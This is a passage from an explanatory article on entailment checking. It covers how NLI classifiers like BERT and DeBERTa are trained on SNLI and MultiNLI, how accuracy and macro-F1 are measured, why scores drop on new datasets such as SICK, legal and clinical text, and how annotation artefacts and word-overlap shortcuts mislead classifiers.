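# Checking Entailment in a New Domain: Trained Classifiers and Few-Shot Prompted Language Models

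## What entailment checking is and how a classifier learns it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text, the *hypothesis*, follows from another, the *premise*. A person or program labels each pair *entailment* if the premise supports the hypothesis, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, or *neutral* if the premise leaves it open. Older work calls the task "recognising textual entailment". According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the newer name became more widely used after a 2009 doctoral dissertation by MacCartney.

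The task now has a practical use in checking text against its sources. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, describe NLI models as standard tools for testing whether machine-written text is faithful, and mention fact-checking and source attribution among the uses. To check a summary, one takes the source document as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis. To check a citation, the premise is the cited passage and the hypothesis is the claim that cites it. A question-answering system's answer, such as "8848m", must first be turned into a statement. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, had annotators combine that answer with the question "How high is Mount Everest?" to get "Mount Everest is 8848m high", which a system could then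 check against the retrieved passage. In all these uses, a neutral verdict is a problem, just as a contradiction is, because it means the source does not support the claim.

### How strict the relation is

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if it is impossible for the premise to be true and the hypothesis false. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, show that this does not fit what people mean by textual entailment. Under the logical definition, a premise that contradicts itself entails everything, including that El Paso is the capital of Texas, because it can never be true. The definition also rejects inferences that readers normally make. "There are Algerians in Paris" would not entail "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could in principle come to belong to another country, and "most of the passengers survived" would not entail that some died.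 The paper instead proposes that a premise entails a hypothesis if a human reading the premise would typically be justified in inferring the hypothesis from it.

In NLI, a premise entails a hypothesis if a careful reader would infer the hypothesis from it, which is a looser standard than proof. Giampiccolo and colleagues told their annotators to accept inferences that are very probable but not certain, and to allow common world knowledge, such as the fact that a country's capital lies in that country. But the premise has to support the whole hypothesis, so one unsupported detail is enough for a "no". Entailment also runs in only one direction. For example, a report should entail its summary, but the summary need not entail the report.

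Definitions of entailment differ in how strictly the hypothesis must follow from the premise. The annotation guidelines in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) require the hypothesis to be "definitely true given the premise", while a prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) requires only that it be "most likely true". For contracts, the guidelines in *Know Your Limits* (2026) require that the premise "explicitly guarantees" the hypothesis, and they specifically exclude general plausibility. Two checkers can therefore disagree about a pair without either misreading it. Anyone starting in a new domain has to choose a definition before assessing a checker's accuracy.

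### An example

The following case is invented. The premise is a line from a patient's record:

> The patient started metformin in March and stopped after two weeks because of nausea.

Here are three hypotheses to check against it, with the labels that a careful reader would probably give.

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The patient is taking metformin. | contradiction |
| The patient has tried a diabetes drug. | entailment |
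| The patient has type 2 diabetes. | neutral |

To judge the first, the reader has to keep track of time. The patient did take metformin, and both texts contain the words "patient" and "metformin", but "stopped" reverses the answer. A strict legalistic reading might even make this one neutral, because the patient could have started again later.

The second hypothesis follows only for someone who knows that metformin is a diabetes drug, which the premise does not mention. Like Paris being in France, this is a fact about the world, but fewer people know it. Such knowledge makes a measurable difference in specialist text. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports an experiment by Sadat and Caragea on sentence pairs from computer science journals, in which experts scored 89.3 and non-experts 79.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure explained below.

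The record in the third example gives no diagnosis, so it neither confirms nor rules out the hypothesis. People who know a little medicine may naturally guess type 2 diabetes, because metformin is a first-line treatment for it, as *Patient-specific effects of metformin on the hepatic metabolism in adolescents* notes. But doctors may also prescribe metformin for prediabetes, and the *Metformin* page from Britain's NHS adds diabetes in pregnancy, type 1 diabetes (together with insulin) and polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, formerly called polycystic ovary syndrome. Someone using the "most likely true" standard could still argue for entailment, so a domain with many such cases needs a written rule for them.

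### Where the training pairs come from

A program needs many labelled pairs to learn to assign these labels, and the early contests each offered fewer than a thousand. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built a much larger dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs and is described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Nearly all the premises are photo captions from an existing collection, Flickr30k. About 2,500 crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The three captions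 became the entailment, neutral and contradiction items, so the labels occur equally often. Having workers write to a requested label also left patterns of wording that give the label away, known as annotation artefacts.

The photo solved a problem in earlier datasets, where it was unclear whether two sentences described the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same sinking, and otherwise the pair is neutral. Neither assumption works for every pair. Assuming different events leaves almost no contradictions, while assuming the same event makes a sentence about a court appointment contradict one about somebody's lunch. Because both SNLI captions describe one photo, workers could assume that they referred to the same scene and subjects. Source checking depends on a similar assumption, that the summary and the document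 concern the same patient or event, which can fail when a file covers several patients.

For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels and took the majority of the five as the *gold label*, the answer that counts as correct. At least three labels agreed in 98% of cases, and all five in 58%. Annotators agreed least about neutral. Although the instructions said "definitely", annotators were lenient in practice. For example, all five accepted that "a soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "some men are playing a sport", though the males might be boys.

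The captions in SNLI describe concrete scenes in short sentences. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) point out that time, belief and words like "should" hardly matter in them. Time does matter in the metformin record. Williams, Nangia and Bowman built their dataset, MultiNLI, with the same method as SNLI but a wider range of sources. It has about 433,000 pairs in ten genres, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 commission. Its premises average 22 words or punctuation marks, against 14 in SNLI. The training data covers only five of the genres. The *matched* test set comes from those five, and the *mismatched* test set comes from the other five.

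Even so, Williams and colleagues left out genres too difficult for untrained annotators, which presumably excludes clinical notes. Hosseini and colleagues add that neither dataset contains reviews, forum discussions or scientific text. Someone checking claims in one of those fields is therefore working outside the usual training data.

### From a pair of texts to three probabilities

Most NLI classifiers of the past several years start from an *encoder*, a neural network that turns a text into lists of numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained the best-known encoder, BERT, on books and Wikipedia. In this stage, called pretraining, BERT learned to fill in words hidden from the text and to tell whether one passage followed another. Pretraining used no entailment labels. Today, classifiers often start from DeBERTa, a later encoder.

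To judge the metformin record against "The patient is taking metformin", the program joins the two texts into one sequence, with a classification marker at the front and a separator between them, and splits the words into pieces called tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token, its position and which of the two texts it belongs to. The vectors pass through 12 layers in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. In every layer, each token's vector is updated with information from all the other tokens in both texts, so "stopped" in the premise can affect how the network represents "is taking" in the hypothesis.

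Only one vector matters at the end, the one that belongs to the marker at the front. It has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT and 1,024 in the larger, and it stands for the pair as a whole. Call it C. A final layer multiplies C by a table of weights W, with one row per label, to give three scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(C Wᵀ), where the probability of label *i* is exp(scoreᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all three labels.

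Suppose the scores are 2 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and 0 for entailment. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs contradiction, the most probable label. It does this in what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls a single forward pass, which is one run through the network without generating any text.

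Before training on entailment, W holds arbitrary values, so the classifier's probabilities are meaningless. Fine-tuning corrects this with labelled pairs. For each pair, the program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the correct label is contradiction and 2.41 if it is entailment. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Devlin and colleagues adjusted all 110 million weights of the smaller BERT this way, though W, the only new part, has just 2,304 weights for a three-label task. Three passes through the training pairs were enough, and each of their fine-tuning runs took about an hour at most on one of Google's specialised processors.

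The classifier is not given a definition of entailment. It learns whatever patterns in the training pairs predict the annotators' labels, including how strictly they judged entailment. Its three probabilities sum to one for any input, even text unlike anything in training. A high probability for neutral means that the classifier groups the pair with those that annotators labeled neutral. It does not indicate that the text differs from the training data.

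In few-shot prompting, the user instead writes a prompt containing the task, usually definitions of the labels, a few labelled pairs called *demonstrations*, and the new pair. A large language model then generates the label as a word, without any change to its weights. The textbook chapter *Masked Language Models* calls prompting the most common way to use a pretrained language model, with fine-tuning as the alternative. Prompting is attractive in a new domain because it needs only a handful of labelled examples rather than several hundred thousand. The user can also change the standard from "most likely true" to "explicitly guaranteed" by editing a sentence, whereas a classifier would need new training data. Whether the model follows the edited sentence depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

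### Measuring how well a checker does

The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of items on which the checker's label matches the gold label. It works well on SNLI, where the labels are balanced, so always giving the most common one scores only about 34%. Real data is usually unbalanced. If 100 pairs from hospital records were 80 neutral, 15 entailment and 5 contradiction, a program that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of 80% but miss all 5 contradictions.

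*Macro-F1* is low for such a program. For each label, *precision* is the share of the checker's uses of the label that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the items with that gold label that the checker finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The always-neutral program has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 on neutral, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 is 0 on the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.30.

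Both measures depend on where the test items come from. *In-distribution* testing uses held-out items from the dataset that supplied the training pairs, and *out-of-distribution* testing uses items from a different dataset. In-distribution scores on NLI are high. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) lists 92.4% accuracy for a ready-made DeBERTa classifier on whole sentences. Individual SNLI annotators matched the gold label only 89.0% of the time, even though their own votes helped to decide that label. The classifier had half a million training examples from which to learn how this particular crowd labels pairs, so its higher score does not show that it reads better than people do.

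MultiNLI's mismatched set was an early attempt at a harder test, but it was only slightly harder. The larger BERT scored 86.7% on the matched genres and 85.9% on the mismatched ones. The genres differ, but the same pool of workers produced both sets under the same instructions. Scores fall further when the test items come from a different dataset. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) trained a large DeBERTa on SNLI. It scored 93.1% on SNLI's own test items, but averaged 79.5% on five test sets from other datasets and 48.4% on six harder ones.

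## Testing whether a classifier trained on one dataset works on another

Since a classifier's accuracy can fall so far outside its own dataset, anyone who wants to use a ready-made one on new text should first measure it on such text. The test involves no training:

1. Fix the classifier. Do not train it further, and do not choose among several versions by looking at their scores on the new data.
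2. Choose a target set that other people built from other text, as close as possible to the text the classifier will have to check.
3. Map the classifier's labels onto the labels of the target set.
4. Run the classifier over the target set and count, for each gold label, how many items it gets right.
5. Put the accuracy beside two other numbers. One is the classifier's in-distribution score. The other is the majority-class score, which a program gets by always giving the target set's commonest label.

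A classifier's accuracy on a new dataset can be misleading without the majority-class score, which is easy to forget. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) report in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* that a BERT model trained on SNLI scores 90.6% on SNLI and 64.2% on SciTail, a dataset of science-exam statements. The SciTail score is only 1.3 points above the 62.9% from always answering "neutral".

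### Mapping the labels

SciTail pairs each statement, made from an exam question and a candidate answer, with a sentence from the web. It has no contradiction label. Several other datasets have only "entailment" and "not entailment". A classifier with three outputs therefore needs a rule for turning them into two. Zhang and colleagues used two rules. For datasets with a "not entailment" label, they added the probabilities of contradiction and neutral. For SciTail, they dropped contradiction and rescaled the other two probabilities to sum to one. A third option is to take the most probable of the three labels and count either contradiction or neutral as "not entailment".

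These rules can disagree. Here are two invented outputs, with the probabilities in the order contradiction, neutral, entailment:

| Output | Top label, then merge | Add contradiction and neutral | Drop contradiction and rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 | entailment | not entailment (0.60) | entailment (0.62) |
| 0.90, 0.04, 0.06 | not entailment | not entailment (0.94) | entailment (0.60) |

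In the second row, the classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.90. Dropping contradiction leaves 0.04 for neutral and 0.06 for entailment, and 0.06 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.60, so the pair is labeled entailment. This is defensible on SciTail, where contradiction is never the right answer. A tool for checking summaries should instead add the probabilities of contradiction and neutral, because dropping contradiction would label the worst errors as supported. The tester should choose the rule before seeing any scores, since choosing it afterwards is another way of fitting the classifier to the target dataset.

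A mapping only matches the names of labels. The label "contradiction" can have different meanings in two datasets, and such a difference mattered in the best-known experiment of this kind.

### Six models and three datasets

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2019), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models that were then among the best. Two of them, BiLSTM-max and HBMP, encode each sentence separately and then compare the results. ESIM compares the two sentences with each other as it processes them. KIM does the same and adds information from WordNet, a database of relations between words. The fifth model combines ESIM with ELMo, an early pretrained language model, and the sixth is the smaller version of BERT.

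They trained each model on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on both together, then tested it on these two datasets and on SICK. SICK has 9,840 sentence pairs, drawn from photo and video captions, whose labels depend on negation, relative clauses and similar constructions. SNLI and SICK therefore cover much the same subjects, while SNLI and MultiNLI were collected by the same method, with nearly the same instructions to workers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the same trained model's in-distribution score in brackets.

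| Trained on → tested on | BiLSTM-max | HBMP | ESIM | KIM | ESIM + ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → SNLI | 86.1 | 86.6 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| SNLI → MultiNLI | 55.7 (−30.4) | 56.3 (−30.3) | 59.2 (−28.8) | 61.7 (−26.9) | 64.2 (−24.4) | 75.5 (−14.9) |
| SNLI → SICK | 54.5 (−31.6) | 53.1 (−33.5) | 54.3 (−33.7) | 55.8 (−32.8) | 56.7 (−31.9) | 56.9 (−33.5) |
| MultiNLI → MultiNLI | 73.1 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
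| MultiNLI → SNLI | 63.8 (−9.3) | 65.3 (−7.9) | 66.4 (−10.4) | 68.5 (−8.8) | 69.1 (−11.1) | 80.4 (−3.6) |
| MultiNLI → SICK | 54.1 (−19.0) | 54.1 (−19.1) | 47.9 (−28.9) | 50.9 (−26.4) | 51.4 (−28.8) | 55.0 (−29.0) |
| Both → SNLI | 86.1 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| Both → SICK | 54.5 (−31.6) | 55.0 (−31.1) | 54.5 (−33.0) | 54.6 (−31.6) | 57.1 (−31.7) | 59.1 (−31.5) |

The average drop was 24.9 points. KIM had done best in an earlier test by other researchers, who made each hypothesis by changing one word of the premise, but its lexical knowledge gave it no advantage here. BERT was the only model that generalized reasonably well between SNLI and MultiNLI, but it did about as badly as the others on SICK.

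The SICK results look even worse against a majority-class score, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't give. About 56.5% of SICK is neutral. Only four of the 18 results on SICK beat a program that always answers "neutral", and the best beats it by less than three points.

After training on SNLI, BERT worked on MultiNLI but failed on SICK. Their explanation is that pretraining helps when two datasets are similar enough. MultiNLI differs from SNLI mainly in vocabulary and style, and BERT had already seen a wide range of both in books and Wikipedia. SICK defines contradiction more narrowly. In one SICK pair, the premise describes a child running over fallen leaves, and the hypothesis describes a child lying on a leaf-covered gravel road. BERT labeled the pair a contradiction, as it had learned to do from SNLI, where both captions describe the same photo. SICK labels it neutral because the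 sentences could describe two different children. A model can't learn which convention a dataset follows by pretraining on more text.

Conventions are probably only part of the explanation. The evidence is a handful of randomly chosen errors, and some of them have nothing to do with conventions. BERT also labeled the pair "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" as neutral, though almost anyone would call it a contradiction.

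A reader might reasonably object that the bracketed figures reflect more than lost skill.

The size of a drop also depends on how hard each dataset is. BERT loses 14.9 points going from SNLI to MultiNLI and only 3.6 going the other way, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take the smaller drop as a sign that training on several genres helps. But MultiNLI is harder even for a BERT trained on it, which scores 84.0%. The SNLI-trained BERT scores 8.5 points below that, while on SNLI the MultiNLI-trained BERT scores 10.0 points below the SNLI-trained one. By this measure, BERT loses more going from MultiNLI to SNLI, and the same reversal holds for the other five models.

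### Fourteen target sets

A single target set can be unusual, as SICK is, so Zhang and colleagues tested SNLI-trained models on 14 sets and averaged the accuracies. BERT fell from 90.6% on SNLI to an average of 62.2%, and it was the only one of nine neural models to average above 60%. They also trained a random forest classifier on 19 hand-made features, such as word overlap and difference in length. It scored only 54.0% on SNLI but averaged 53.2% across the 14 sets, higher than three neural models that had beaten it by 19 to 30 points on SNLI.

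The scores slightly overstate how well these models would do in a new domain with no labelled data, because training stopped when each model did best on labelled validation items from the target sets.

Their majority-class average of 47.1% also looks too low. They list a majority score of 5.9% for CB, a small dataset about what speakers commit themselves to, although 48.0% of its items are contradictions. The baseline seems to use "neutral" for every dataset that has that label, even when another label is more common. Using the most common label in each dataset, based on their label counts, raises the average to about 52.6%, which leaves BERT less than ten points ahead.

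That lead comes from six of the sets. BERT beats always guessing the most common label by almost 40 points on each half of MultiNLI, and by 10 to 24 points on four others, including RTE, which collects items from the early entailment contests. It leads by less than two points on SciTail and two sets about what a pronoun refers to, and trails on the remaining five, including SICK. The average of 62.2% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on almost any one of the 14 sets, and a user would learn more from the two or three that resemble their own text.

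### Statute law

*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026), a study of contradictions within privacy policies, cites a legal competition result in which a large DeBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI reached only 66.34% on statute law. The paper uses this result as evidence that such models degrade on legal text.

The score comes from the 2023 round of COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing. The premise is one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code, and the hypothesis is a statement from the bar exam. Systems answer "yes" if the articles entail the statement and "no" otherwise. A small change in wording can change the answer. Under Article 126, the right to rescind an act lapses five years after it becomes possible to ratify the act. One exam statement repeats the article almost word for word but counts the five years from the act itself, so the answer is "no".

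*Overview and Discussion of the Competition on Legal Information, Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE) 2023* (Goebel, Kano and colleagues, 2024) gives the entry's official result as 67 correct answers out of 101. This matches Brackin's figure of 66.34%, but Brackin leaves out a training step. The team started from a DeBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, then fine-tuned it on the competition's own bar-exam training questions, relabelling "yes" as entailment and "no" as contradiction. The score therefore does not show how a classifier trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI would do, though there is little reason to expect it to do better.

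Always answering "no" would have scored 51.49%, and the best official entry, a prompted language model, scored 78.22%. Because there are so few questions, the 95% confidence interval around 66.34% is wide, from about 57% to 75%. Exams also vary from year to year. The winning system scored 80% on one earlier exam and 65% on another.

The accuracy on each label is more worrying than the overall accuracy. The classifier got 38 of the 49 questions whose answer was "yes" right, but only 29 of the 52 whose answer was "no". More than a third of the statements it accepted (23 of 61) did not follow from the law.

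Brackin uses an NLI classifier only as a screen, to pick out pairs of statements that three language models then judge. This limits the harm from false alarms, but a contradiction that the classifier misses is never passed to the language models. No human expert checked the final verdicts, and Brackin acknowledges that their precision is unknown.

### Comparing classifiers with human readers

Summaries and chatbot answers don't come with official answers, as the bar exam does, so somebody has to read a sample and compare. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, did this for clinical trials. Three language models summarised 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. A small ready-made DeBERTa classifier took the trial record as the premise and each sentence of a summary as a hypothesis, and Williams averaged the entailment probabilities over each summary. One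 annotator then graded 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness.

The rank correlation between the classifier's average and the annotator's overall grade was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.53. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the summaries in the same order, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. For unsupported claims, the most common fault in the summaries, the correlation was −0.06.

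Williams explains this by saying that entailment measures a sentence's consistency with the record, so a plausible invention can still score well. But consistency only separates neutral from contradiction, so a classifier that applied the labels correctly would call a plausible invention neutral and give it a low entailment probability. More likely, this classifier does not work on trial records, or 51 grades from a single annotator are too noisy to show that it does.

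Giving the language models related research abstracts raised the average entailment probability, as measured by the same classifier, by 0.0125. The change was small but statistically significant because there were 1,800 pairs of summaries. The annotator graded only the original summaries, so we don't know whether a reader would find the new ones more faithful.

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) uses short, everyday sentences, which are much closer to what NLI classifiers train on. Two language models listed what 30 such texts state or imply, and people labelled each item factual, deducible or wrong. The researchers then turned the items into sentences and classified them with a large DeBERTa trained on MultiNLI, using the original text as the premise. They did this separately for each language model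 and each of two text sources, giving four results per label.

The classifier labelled 85% to 97% of the factual items as entailed. For deducible items, the share ranged from 17% to 72%, but the items it didn't label as entailed are not clearly errors, because "deducible" is a looser standard than entailment. For items that people had called wrong, the share ranged from 0% to 86%. These groups were probably tiny, since 86% is what six items out of seven would give. The classifier accepted that a girl steals, based on a text in which a sales associate accuses her of stealing, and that a man experiences cold weather, based on a text in which he anticipates it. It also gave a high entailment probability to the meaningless fragment "Bar is at". It made the opposite error with a sentence saying that Jesse helped a friend study even though she had homework to do, which it took to contradict the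 statement that she had homework.

### What failure looks like in use

Without human labels, a classifier's errors can be mistaken for findings about the text. Hasan (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, asked four chatbots 100 questions about epidemics in Bangladesh. A BART classifier trained on MultiNLI compared the 400 answers with passages from official reports and journal articles. It labelled 246 answers neutral (61.5%), 131 contradiction (32.8%) and only 23 entailment (5.8%), none of them from GPT-4.

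Hasan attributes the neutral labels to the chatbots' hedged style and calls the contradictions "factual divergence from authoritative sources". That may be right, but the answers may also have been true and added details missing from the passage, in which case neutral was the correct label and not a sign of a bad answer. Or the classifier may have labeled epidemiological reports poorly. All three explanations would produce similar label counts, and Hasan did not compare the classifier's labels with human ones. The study was also meant to include grades from two language models, but Hasan notes that the scores in this run were synthetic because a data file was missing, so they cannot show which explanation is right either.

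A lopsided count of labels is therefore a reason to look more closely. Reading fifty of the answers labelled neutral beside their passages would probably have shown which explanation was right. A balanced count doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, because a classifier can use each label a third of the time and still assign it to the wrong pairs.

### Whether one new dataset predicts another

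Someone without labelled data might hope to skip this work by picking a classifier that did well on some other unfamiliar dataset. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI, and tested them on seven other datasets. They removed all neutral items, so guessing scores 50%. These are the accuracies of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples:

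| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MultiNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

A user who chose between the two models by their SciTail scores would pick OPT, which performs at about chance on PAWS, a set of paraphrases and near-paraphrases with scrambled words. The two models score almost the same on MultiNLI and RTE, so those datasets would hardly help the user choose.

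The main analysis asks something narrower: when a model gets better on one new dataset during training, does it also get better on another? Simply correlating the two scores would be misleading, because both tend to rise as the model learns the task. Boglioni and colleagues therefore measured each model at many points during training and used its in-distribution score to predict its score on each new dataset. They kept the residual, the difference between the actual and the predicted score. Suppose that a model at 90% on SNLI should score 70% on RTE and 60% on PAWS, and in fact scores 73% and 56%. The residuals are +3 and −4. The correlation between the two series of residuals over the whole of training is the *partial correlation*:

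ρ = corr(e₁, e₂), where e = actual score − score predicted from in-distribution accuracy.

The partial correlations between datasets showed no clear pattern. The same two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations consistently stronger.

The study fine-tuned language models on a few examples, and an encoder trained on half a million pairs could behave differently. The researchers also could not determine whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. The lack of neutral items is a larger gap for source checking, because a detail that a summary adds without support should be labeled neutral. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a model that learns to spot such details in one dataset can spot them in another.

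## Why a trained classifier fails on new text

A low score on a new dataset can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. A classifier that relies on the wording of the hypothesis will not improve by learning more medical terms, and one that follows a different definition of "neutral" may not be making mistakes. Most of the experiments that separate these causes date from 2018 to 2020. Their scores are out of date, but the training data is still in use. The 2026 studies by Hasan and by De Santis and colleagues both used classifiers trained on MultiNLI. Prompted language models can also respond to some of the same cues.

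### Hypotheses that give away the label

On SNLI, a program that never sees the premise does much better than always giving the most common label, though it should do no better. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier using only the words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypotheses. This *hypothesis-only classifier* labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against 34.3% for the most common label. On MultiNLI's matched genres it scored 53.9%, against 35.4%.

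The clues come from the way people write to order. A worker who needs a false caption for a photo of some activity can simply write that the people are asleep. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured such clues by taking each word and working out what share of the hypotheses containing it had a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

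Of the hypotheses with "sleeping", 88% were contradictions, as were all 52 with "Nobody". Workers wrote neutral captions by adding a detail that the premise left open, so 93% of the hypotheses with "tall" were neutral. For entailment they used a more general word, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. Even "cat" is associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the original photos show dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits, since the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors" and the sample neutral caption ended in "to catch a stick".

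Deleting a list of words would not solve the problem, because the classifier succeeds by combining many weak clues. None of the five words that best indicate contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. Length is also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

Datasets for which people only judged ready-made pairs tend to have fewer clues, but some still have them. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets. It beat the majority-class score on six, but gained nothing on SICK. FN+ contains unsupported hypotheses made by replacing a word in the premise. The replacements often spoiled the grammar, and bad grammar became the clue. Anyone who makes test items by editing true sentences runs the same risk. Another dataset, SPR, has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient",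 which a program can judge from general knowledge. General knowledge is a more legitimate basis for an answer than bad grammar, but it is no better for source checking, because the program still ignores the source.

Classifiers that see both texts may also use these clues. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, one of the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis later tested, scored 92.6% on the easy items and 71.3% on the hard ones. Part of this gap may exist because the hard items are more difficult in other ways or have doubtful gold labels. ESIM also used the premise a good deal, or it would not have reached 71.3% on the hard items. But the clues don't carry over to other data. When Zhang and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI on their 14 outside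 datasets, it averaged 45.8%, slightly below even the low majority-class figure for those datasets.

A practitioner can check for this fault without labels by running the classifier on the real pairs, then again with each hypothesis paired with a premise from an unrelated document. An unrelated premise supports almost nothing, so the entailment verdicts should nearly disappear, and any that remain must come largely from the hypothesis. Contradiction verdicts are harder to interpret, because training on SNLI teaches a classifier to treat both texts as descriptions of one scene. The practitioner can also test true statements with negative wording. For example, the metformin record supports "The patient is no longer taking metformin", but "no" is a strong cue for contradiction in SNLI.

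### Shared words taken for entailment

Workers also wrote entailed captions by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in 8.8% of SNLI's entailed items, but in only 0.2% of the others. So when all the words match, "entailment" is correct about 96% of the time.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to check whether classifiers had learned rules of this kind. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs, and the hypothesis uses only words from the premise in all of them. The pairs target three rules that often work but sometimes fail. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a BERT model trained on MultiNLI.

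| Rule: the premise entails... | A pair for which the rule fails | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| any unbroken stretch of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| any complete clause or phrase in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

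The average of about 55% is close to chance, but the errors were one-sided, with BERT answering "entailment" to nearly every pair. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", BERT got every pair wrong. Crowd workers also found the sentences somewhat hard, scoring 76%, while three linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were not following these rules.

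BERT can learn to tell such sentences apart. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to MultiNLI's training data, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs with relative clauses rose from 18% to 84% even when the researchers left those pairs out of training, so BERT had not simply memorised all the templates. But when they left out entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy on those fell from 100% to zero. The training data still contained non-entailed passives, and BERT had apparently learned from them to reject all passives, a new shortcut.

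In the 2025 experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, large language models trained on a few SNLI pairs still did poorly on HANS. The DeBERTa classifier made a similar error when it accepted "a girl steals" because the sentence said a sales associate accused her of stealing. It treated part of the sentence as if the whole sentence guaranteed it.

Shared words are a particular danger in checking summaries, which naturally reuse the words of the source. A summary that reverses who did what may pass. To test for this, take about fifty sentences from the target documents and write a false hypothesis for each out of its own words:

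- "The clinic referred the patient to the hospital" becomes "The hospital referred the patient to the clinic".
- "If the fever returns, the patient should stop the drug" becomes "The patient should stop the drug".

Including some true hypotheses that also reuse the premise's words prevents a classifier from doing well by always rejecting. The false hypotheses that it labels as entailed show how much it relies on word overlap.

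### Missing knowledge of words

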